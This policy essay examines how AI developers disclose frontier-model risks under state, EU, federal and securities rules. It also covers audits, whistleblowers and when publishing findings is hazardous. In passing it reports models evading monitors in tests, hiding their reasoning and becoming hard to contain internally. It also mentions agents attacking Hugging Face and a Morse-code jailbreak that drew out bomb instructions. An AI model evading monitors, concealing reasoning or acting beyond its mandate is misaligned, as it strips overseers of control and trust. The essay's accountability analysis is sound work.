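For such models, the developer's framework must describe how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from that use, but need not send the assessment itself. Summaries are due every three months by default. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change. The public cannot obtain the summaries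 through a records request.

The three months between summaries can be longer than the time a company uses a model internally before announcing it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A company could start using such a model just after sending one summary and announce it before the next was due, so the state might learn of it no earlier than the public.

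Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, which would tie the report to the event that creates the risk. The report would argue that the model is safe to use. Developers would confidentially give regulators evidence about threats posed by their own staff, and leave most of it out of the public summary.

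### Redactions, audits and fines

Developers may redact public documents only when "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's open-ended list of reasons. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and must keep the full text for five years. But they decide what is necessary, and they don't have to weigh the harm from publishing against the benefit to the public. The laws also don't require them to send the state the unredacted documents. An attorney general who doubted a redaction would probably have to open an investigation to see what it covered.

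From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, a check that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among the three states. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency and internal-use summaries. Those rules include limits on redaction, so the auditor could presumably object to unnecessary redactions.

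The company and the auditor must have no financial interest in each other, apart from a fee that does not depend on the result. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly also let the company send the redacted version to the state, so only the auditor is certain to see the full evidence. The audit covers compliance and internal controls, so a company could pass it while its models remained dangerous.

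Suitable auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence.

The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for counting as "large", would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for a first violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case. These fines, the law's main penalties, apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing them.

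### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which can be long before release.

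The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The details are in the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined, so Meta must show that it complies in some other way.

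Under the chapter, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its full framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The signatory may redact these documents only where national security laws require it. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the model report up to 15 business days late if it first supplies an interim version.

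The European public gets summaries of the framework and the model report only to the extent that publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Europeans therefore have a weaker claim to a summary than Californians do, but European regulators can read passages that Californian regulators would not automatically receive.

The Code's deadline for reporting an incident depends on the kind of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach even if it injures no one, a case the state laws don't cover.

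How the Act applies to internal models is less clear, because most of its duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. The Act's preamble treats a developer's own use of a model as a market release if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the Union. A model that only speeds up research inside a laboratory might meet neither condition. Maheshwari and colleagues nonetheless count the Code among the rules that require developers to report on risks from internal use. A developer that has signed the Code would also find it hard to argue that such risks were irrelevant to a later release.

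EU fines can be much larger than American ones. A company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could owe up to €300 million.

### Federal testing in the United States

The US federal government gains access to models by agreement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the following year. The agreements let government scientists test major new models before and after release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback, working closely with its British counterpart, now called AISI.

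In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised a framework for testing these models by the beginning of August but had not released it by September, so outsiders did not know what standards the government was applying. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even disclose that a test took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

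The White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News, so the official reason for the secrecy is unclear. One plausible reason is that publishing a detailed framework could help developers train their models to pass the tests, or help attackers learn which weaknesses officials had found hardest to detect. These concerns apply mainly to test questions, methods and results, and less to the general standards a model has to meet.

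The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has urged the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the group argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law, and he saw the secrecy as part of a wider lack of openness in the administration. The government could meet much of this objection by publishing its standards and keeping the test questions confidential. Without the standards, the public would learn almost nothing about a model's safety from a statement that it had been through federal review.

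The US government has also reportedly asked developers to let its agencies test new models before AISI does. British law gives AISI no right to access, so AISI depends on the companies' cooperation and cannot insist on testing earlier. If a developer allowed 30 days for government testing and the US agencies took the first three weeks, AISI would have nine days left. Testing in parallel would avoid this and would better fit the collaboration planned in the 2024 agreements. The EU's AI Office would usually see the evidence later than AISI or the US agencies, since the Code requires a model report only by the day of release.

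The federal arrangements do not replace the state laws. Each of the three states can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least equivalent to its own, though Illinois also requires equivalent audits. A voluntary framework for testing models before release does not seem to qualify, but Latham & Watkins suggest that a fuller federal framework covering audits, incident reports and risk assessments might.

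### What companies must tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public takes on further duties under US securities law. It must publish a prospectus before the sale, then annual and quarterly reports, and notices of certain major events, usually within four business days of the event. It can submit a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission confidentially, but must make it public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The company must disclose the information required in each document and must not mislead investors by leaving out something material, but it does not have to reveal everything they might want to know.

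The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that an omitted fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, because it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court held that the materiality of an event that might never happen depends on both its probability and the size of its effect on the company. A 2% chance of an accident that would bankrupt a developer could therefore be material, while a loss of a few thousand dollars would not be, even if it were certain.

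This test measures importance to investors, which can differ greatly from importance to public safety. The hospital finding might be immaterial if the developer could fix its safeguards cheaply and expected no lawsuits, even though the hospitals urgently needed to know about it. If the same finding forced the developer to cancel its main product, the cancellation would probably be material, but investors might learn of it without learning which software the model could attack.

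A prospectus must describe the main risks of the investment, and a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had said in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed, although Google had discovered a flaw that exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+. An AI developer might face a similar claim if it warned investors that its models "could" evade its controls when it had already seen them do so.

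Investors who sue over a material omission in a prospectus generally do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, so companies have particular reason to be careful there. This may help explain why Anthropic announced in a prospectus that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. The public reports that the state laws require at release concern individual models, so they would not clearly have had to cover the direction of the company's research as a whole.

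A listed company must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably qualify even if it injured nobody, because the weights are among a developer's most valuable assets. The US attorney general can delay the notice if immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

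Securities law also limits selective disclosure. Under Regulation FD, a listed company that gives material information to investors or market analysts must generally give it to the public too. The rule does not stop a developer from briefing a government agency, or from warning the maker of the hospital software in confidence before telling anyone else.

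## How much can a reader rely on what developers publish?

California, New York and Illinois make developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, but let them choose which tests to run and which scores to show. A reader of a system card or risk report must therefore judge whether the document contains enough evidence to support its conclusions, and whether to believe it. Researchers have measured completeness several times since 2025 and mostly found it poor. Credibility is harder to measure, because a company that successfully hid something would look the same as one with nothing to hide.

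### What a result after safeguards leaves out

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six developers had published about models from 2024. Only OpenAI, in its system card for o1, gave a detailed comparison of versions with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards on. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often that version still refused. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which left unclear which version it had tested. DeepSeek published no safety tests with V3.

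Bowen and colleagues then tested four models themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated what each model knew from its answers to about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions relate to dangerous knowledge but are mild enough that the models almost never refused them. The researchers also had an AI model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that an automatic filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model helped.

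| Model | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model helped with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If the developers had published only the right-hand column, which shows how the models behave with safeguards on, readers could not have told from it that o1 most needed protection from theft. In that column, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe. But a thief who stole all three models and retrained them to stop refusing would learn much more chemistry from o1 than from Gemini. Only o1 would score above 60% correct, the line the researchers drew to illustrate where dangerous knowledge might begin.

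The left-hand column can also mislead, because it makes o1 and GPT-4o look alike even though GPT-4o helped with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with at most 15%.

These numbers are rough. Thirty-nine requests is a small sample, an AI model graded the answers, and knowing chemistry is not the same as being able to make a weapon. Developers have since replaced all four models, but the same problem would arise with any model whose safeguards someone can remove.

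A company could reply that it only needs to show either that its model knows nothing dangerous or that it refuses reliably. Bowen and colleagues answer that both results help people plan. A harmless model's refusal rate suggests whether the same safeguards would hold on a more dangerous successor, and a well-guarded model's knowledge shows how bad a failure of its safeguards would be. They accept that testing without safeguards adds work, since a company may have to build a version that refuses nothing and then keep it secure.

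### Whether readers can check a test

Even a pair of results means little to a reader who does not know how the company obtained them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and scored, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability, how the model performed, how people performed, and how the company interpreted the result. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

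In the invented hospital finding, a model broke into hospital software in 6 of 10 trials. If the trials were independent, a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% would fit that result at the 95% confidence level. Sixty successes in 100 trials would narrow the range to between about 50% and 70%. A card that gave only "60%" would hide this difference, so STREAM asks for the number of test items and runs and for a measure of uncertainty. It also asks what score would have indicated a dangerous ability, and whether the company chose that score before running the test. Otherwise, a company could see the 6 out of 10 and then set the threshold at 8.

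Some of these details could help an attacker. A developer can leave them out without losing points under STREAM if it gives them to an independent body, such as AISI, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

STREAM rates only the reporting, so a company could score full marks for a clear account of a badly designed test, or of a good test that showed its model to be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent model reports to check whether different readers would reach similar marks, then clarified STREAM's wording. They did not publish a ranking of companies.

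In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured current reporting on a much larger scale, though for AI tests in general, not just tests for danger. They gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks). In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported on the same model and test, the outside testers provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none.

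Ghosh and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. A reader therefore usually has only one score, and a second would often differ by enough to matter for a model near a capability threshold. However, the researchers worked from public databases, so some of the missing settings may appear in documents that those databases don't include.

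### Whether readers can tell if a company kept its promises

Readers might also compare a system card with the company's own framework to see whether the company did what it promised. This is difficult because the frameworks themselves score poorly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

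A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting practices that at least one other company already considers workable. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The combined best practices would score 75% there, and the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

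All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they measure them. If a company promises to hold back any model that poses an "unacceptable" risk and then releases a model, a reader cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or judged the risk acceptable. Some companies also weakened their frameworks when they revised them, without explaining why.

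These scores measure what companies have written, so a careless company that writes well will score higher than a careful one that writes little. The criteria are also demanding. Nuclear operators had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as frontier AI. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score may be out of date.

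### Harms that companies did not mention

Readers can also judge completeness in hindsight, by checking whether companies had warned of the harms that later occurred. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, did this for companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, then sorted both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had a filing from before the event and one from after. AI models did most of the sorting, and their results closely matched the judgments of a human who checked samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

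In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had covered. The same month, changes to Google's search system cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of risk the filings had not covered.

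Companies are disclosing more. The share of incidents whose risk type they never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But this measure is generous, since a general sentence about the risks of a company's AI can count as a mention. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. In the 845 cases where a company mentioned the risk both before and after the incident, it left the passage unchanged in 378 and made only general edits in 368.

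The study is less informative about frontier developers because it covers only companies that file with the Commission. It leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The missing warnings are not evidence that anyone broke the law, because disclosure under securities law depends on what matters to investors. The pattern suggests that companies mention a harm when it could cost them money, so these filings are not a reliable source on harm to everyone else.

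### How companies have managed evidence about their own products

A report may be incomplete because its authors were rushed, because the missing details were dangerous, or because the company wanted to hide something, as companies in other industries have done. Ezell and Bucknall draw on that history in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* to describe four ways a company can manage information about risk.

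A company can influence what research exists. For decades the tobacco industry funded sympathetic scientists and relied on flawed studies to promote smoking as safe, as McCaslin and colleagues recount. AI developers have this influence too, because they run most of the tests on their own models and can change those tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge into open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret such a change only if the company documents it well. No public evidence shows that a developer has avoided a test for fear of the result, although a developer could easily do so.

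A company can also control who sees the results. In the early 2000s, the drug maker Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market, exposing many patients to heart risks. AI developers have withheld relevant information too. OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' posts on a German wiki when outside researchers found them, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Neither case amounts to what Merck did. Anthropic declared its redactions and let METR describe their effect. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it meant to hide the wiki episode or had not decided how to handle such cases.

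The third method is to influence how much people trust the evidence. The Tobacco Institute, the American industry's lobbying group, ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" for lawyers, executives and friendly organisations. *INDRA* (2026), which describes a tool for searching industry archives, presents the college as part of a wider effort that included coaching court witnesses. AI companies have sought control over what outside reviewers may publish, and some have made their models look better on ordinary performance tests by using competitors' outdated scores for comparison. No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has organised a campaign to discredit findings about danger.

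Finally, a company can avoid acknowledging a risk. The asbestos industry promoted its products as harmless although its own research contradicted this, and tobacco lawyers held seminars on "caution in writing". Among AI developers, Allmendinger and colleagues found that Meta had added AI agents to the risks in its filings without acknowledging that this risk had already materialised. Unlike the tobacco companies, though, Anthropic and OpenAI often talk about the general danger of their technology.

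There is good evidence that AI developers influence and withhold information, and little evidence that they do it to deceive. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the proof in the tobacco case came from internal documents, and nobody has a comparable archive for an AI company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that litigation eventually revealed the tobacco information, after devastating harm to public health. Researchers can now find 2,936 documents about the College of Tobacco Knowledge alone.

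### Whether the warnings are advertising

Critics also suspect AI developers of exaggerating the danger. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, and one that calls for regulation may hope the rules will burden its rivals.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* gave reasons in June 2026 to be suspicious of such warnings. Within about two weeks, both companies had warned publicly that AI was advancing faster than society could manage, and both had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had also released its most capable public model yet. The article accepted that the companies might sincerely want rules that applied to everyone, but argued that they lost nothing by issuing warnings, which could serve as "reputational insurance" if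 something went wrong.

A reader can test both suspicions by asking what a company gains and loses by a particular disclosure. If the company would lose a lot by making a false statement, the reader has more reason to believe what it says.

| Disclosure | What the company may gain | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| General warning about AI | Attention, influence over regulation | Very little |
| Long list of risks in a prospectus | Protection from lawsuits by investors | Some investors, if rivals' lists look milder |
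| Claim that its own model is low-risk | Sales, fewer restrictions | Its reputation, and possibly a fine, if someone can show the claim is false |
| Report of a specific failure in its own model | Credit for honesty | Customers, and freedom from investigation |
| Cancelled or delayed release | A reputation for caution | Revenue, and ground to competitors |

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a general warning. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's section fills 93 of 335 pages. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, used 38 of more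 than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

The length of a company's risk list proves little. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many risks before they sell shares. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk but have little reason to sue it for including one. Early disclosure may also soften the effect of later bad news. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk.

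As Zvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. This is nearly the reverse of what one might expect from a document meant to sell shares if Anthropic used danger as advertising. Anthropic also presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. It may simply be adjusting its tone to its audience, in which case tone is a poor guide to what it believes about the risk.

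The suspicion of lobbying is also hard to settle. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* found it ironic that Anthropic had proposed a safety bill that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. But the state laws use similar figures to define the risks a company must plan for, and they impose duties before anyone is hurt, so a high figure does not by itself make a law weak. People who dismiss the warnings can have interests of their own. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, called the fears a distraction, though he also said labs should shut down if their models prove unsafe.

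The more a disclosure hurts a developer's business, the harder it is to explain as advertising. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It also reported that the earlier Astra model's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's, which gave customers and regulators a specific reason to worry. Such decisions can still serve a company's interests, since releasing an unreliable model could lead to lawsuits, but they deserve more weight than a general essay about risk.

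The same test gives little support to reassuring claims. A company benefits from calling its model safe whether or not it is, and under present reporting standards readers often couldn't show that the claim was false. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that this could change if companies published their safety practices and outsiders verified them. Careful companies would then have some protection from lawsuits, while careless ones would be more exposed. This would give careful companies a reason to disclose more, and readers could reasonably be suspicious of those that stayed silent.

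### What the unnamed employees add

In November 2026, unnamed sources warned Mills about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources had less to gain than the companies. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at the companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees thought executives did not understand how serious the risks had become, and feared they would put profit ahead of safety.

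An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that its responsibility began in training and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputes that models hid their reasoning. IBTimes UK noted that the article included no response from executives to the claim that they would choose profit over safety.

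Employees who speak to a reporter risk their jobs, and any who own shares could lose money. On the morning the article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time in premarket trading, although nobody has shown that the article caused the drop. These risks make the warnings more credible than a company's general statements. Still, readers cannot tell how many of the sources had seen the tests themselves, and some were from outside the companies. Calling a product "too powerful to release" also makes it sound impressive, whoever says it.

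OpenAI's documents support part of the account, because they report that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. No public document lets a reader check the claim that stronger, unreleased models are beyond control. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. That would at least let someone ask the employees what they had seen.

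### Reviewers, auditors and whistleblowers

An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted report can check whether the redacted passages would change its conclusion. METR has done this at Anthropic, where it agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about whether the models had crossed a threshold. Such disagreements show readers that the reviewer is not just repeating what the company told it. METR also examined the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

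Readers still have to trust the reviewer, who needs the company's permission to get access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that most of this access depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. A reviewer who expects to ask for access again also has a reason to keep the company happy.

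Brundage and colleagues propose replacing these arrangements with regular audits by accredited organisations, which could provide four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company, including its use of unreleased models. No audit today can rule out that the company has deceived the auditors about something important, because only the fourth level could do that and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

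Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a company's models can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that auditors state when their findings expire. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should stay accurate longer on matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, than on the safety of its latest model.

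A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and the auditor may soften its findings to keep the contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They are not entirely neutral, since some of them work for organisations that assess AI models or promote auditing.

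An audit of existing documents would also miss a test that the company never ran, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures as well as confirm the company's results. Ezell and Bucknall go further. Their seven kinds of reform include compulsory experiments, changes to liability rules, limits on confidentiality and protection for people who report risks.

Whistleblowers can reveal what neither a reviewer nor an auditor would know to ask about, such as a test that managers cancelled or a result they ignored. But the state laws do not protect employees who go to a newspaper, so they probably did not cover anyone who spoke to Mills. A single employee may also see only part of the evidence, or misunderstand it. Protected access to an auditor would help with both problems, because the employee could point to the missing test and the auditor could find out whether the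 company had a good reason for skipping it.

Outside scrutiny has changed companies' behaviour before. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed the gaps between groups of people in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. In both cases, outsiders could count the injuries or errors and see whether the numbers improved. No comparable count exists for the catastrophic risks that frontier developers describe, so an auditor would have to judge the quality of the developer's tests and reasoning.

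## When can publishing a finding do more harm than withholding it?

Publishing more detail helps outsiders check a developer's claims, but some of that detail could also help an attacker. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the usual term for this problem, and defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. A finding can meet this definition even if publishing it would do more good than harm, so a developer that calls a finding an information hazard still has to justify withholding it.

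### What makes a finding hazardous

The most obvious hazard is publishing instructions for causing harm. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In the invented hospital case, the instructions would be the attack code the model wrote in its six successful trials.

A general idea may be enough to help a skilled person do harm. Other countries learned from the first nuclear explosion that such a bomb was possible, which made it more likely that one of them would build its own. Drawing attention to an idea can be risky even when it is already public, because attackers have many ways to do harm and a warning can narrow their search. Criminals would learn where to look from an announcement that AI models are unusually good at attacking hospital software. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*,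 a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

Knowing a safeguard's weakness helps anyone who wants to get round it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a shared research agenda, cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that was discovered only after release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix such a flaw for every user at once, but it cannot fix copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

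Some information mainly helps competitors. Wasil and colleagues think OpenAI's release of GPT-3 probably sped up the spread of similar models, because it attracted publicity and revealed something about how to build them. A company's loss of its lead doesn't by itself justify keeping the public uninformed. But Wasil and colleagues argue that the public suffers too, because developers in a close race feel more pressure to cut back on safety and open publication helps careless developers as much as careful ones. A company can easily use this argument to protect its profits, so withholding information for this reason needs more scrutiny than refusing to publish attack code.

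### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) took up this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, after the dispute over GPT-2. When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of the model, critics argued that malicious groups could build their own, that defenders needed to study such models, and that secrecy would not work. Two master's students at Brown University built and released a copy to prove the point. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that these arguments came from computer security, where they often hold, and asked whether they also held for AI.

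Publishing a finding gives little help to attackers who would have discovered it anyway. People who argue that attackers would find the information regardless tend to have the most capable ones in mind, such as states with their own researchers. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Suppose that 40 criminal groups could exploit the hospital flaw if they read about it, and that 10 of them could find it unaided. Publication would enable the other 30 to exploit it. AI models may be widening this zone, since a model that writes code can help a less skilled person turn a description into an attack.

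A related argument for publishing is that another team will soon publish the same finding. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every team could justify publishing by saying that another team will. But a developer cannot make that decision for its rivals. If a rival is certain to publish next week, withholding the finding delays both attackers and defenders by a week.

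Publishing a finding can do more harm than withholding it when defenders can't use the information. For example, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a shelter. Defenders may also already know about the finding, particularly if they are large technology companies with their own AI researchers. A warning is most useful when there are many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters. Publishing can also bring in people who were not working on the problem before.

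Information meant for defenders can also help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly so that others could develop ways to detect such articles. When the researchers used a detector to remove the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. A propagandist with access to the detector could filter articles the same way.

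Publishing a weakness is safer when a fix exists and will spread. Programmers can often repair software within weeks, and many programs update themselves. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which works because people normally recognise each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits such social habits, which are hard to change, though they accept that some technical or institutional defence will be possible in many cases.

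Suppose 100 hospitals use the flawed software. Before publication, 10 groups can attack any of them, which makes 1,000 possible pairs of attacker and victim. Publication raises the number of groups to 40, so it reduces the number of pairs only if more than 75 hospitals install the fix. If 90 install it, 400 pairs remain, but if only 50 do, there are 2,000. A private warning to the software's maker might do better, because 100 pairs would remain if 90 hospitals installed the fix and only the original 10 groups knew of the flaw.

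Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They mainly discuss research outputs such as methods, code and trained models. A risk finding often gives an attacker less to work with, so their conclusion applies less strongly there. They also leave out other benefits of openness, such as the chance to hold AI companies to account, so they offer their analysis as one part of a decision about publishing.

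### A software flaw and a biological weapon

In the hospital case, the test supports telling the software's maker about the flaws and publishing them after most hospitals have installed the fix. Attackers could probably have found some of the flaws, the maker can use the details directly, and a fix removes each flaw completely. The main uncertainty is how quickly hospitals will install the fix, since they may have to take equipment out of service to update it.

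The model can still find more flaws after those are repaired. Knowing this helps people who run hospital software, because they can install updates sooner, separate their most important systems from the internet, or search for flaws themselves. A general statement about the model's ability gives criminals a hint but no working attack, so publishing it looks worthwhile even while the individual flaws are still secret.

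Suppose a developer finds that its model can substantially help people with basic training make a biological weapon. If the model is already on sale with weak safeguards, attackers can discover this by asking it. If only the developer's staff can use the model, outsiders have little chance of finding out, so publishing the model's answers to testers is riskier.

The larger difference is that nobody can send people an update that makes them immune. Scientists can develop vaccines against some viruses fairly quickly, but decades of work have not produced one for HIV. If the developer published the model's answers, more groups could attempt an attack, and the number of people protected might not change.

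Defenders can still act on a general warning. The developer can strengthen its safeguards and its protection against theft, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and sequences more carefully, and health agencies can improve outbreak detection. To do this, they need to know that the risk has risen and roughly what kind of help the model gives, but most of them don't need to see what the model actually provides.

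Biologists have sometimes published a finding while withholding its dangerous details. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who found a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin and left its genetic sequence out of their first publication, but shared it with colleagues so that they could develop an antitoxin quickly. In a 2011 dispute over the H5N1 bird flu virus, a US government advisory board recommended that scientists remove key methods from a paper on making the virus spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers then paused such work for a year, and the journal *Science* eventually published the paper. Governments and researchers used the delay to write new safety standards.

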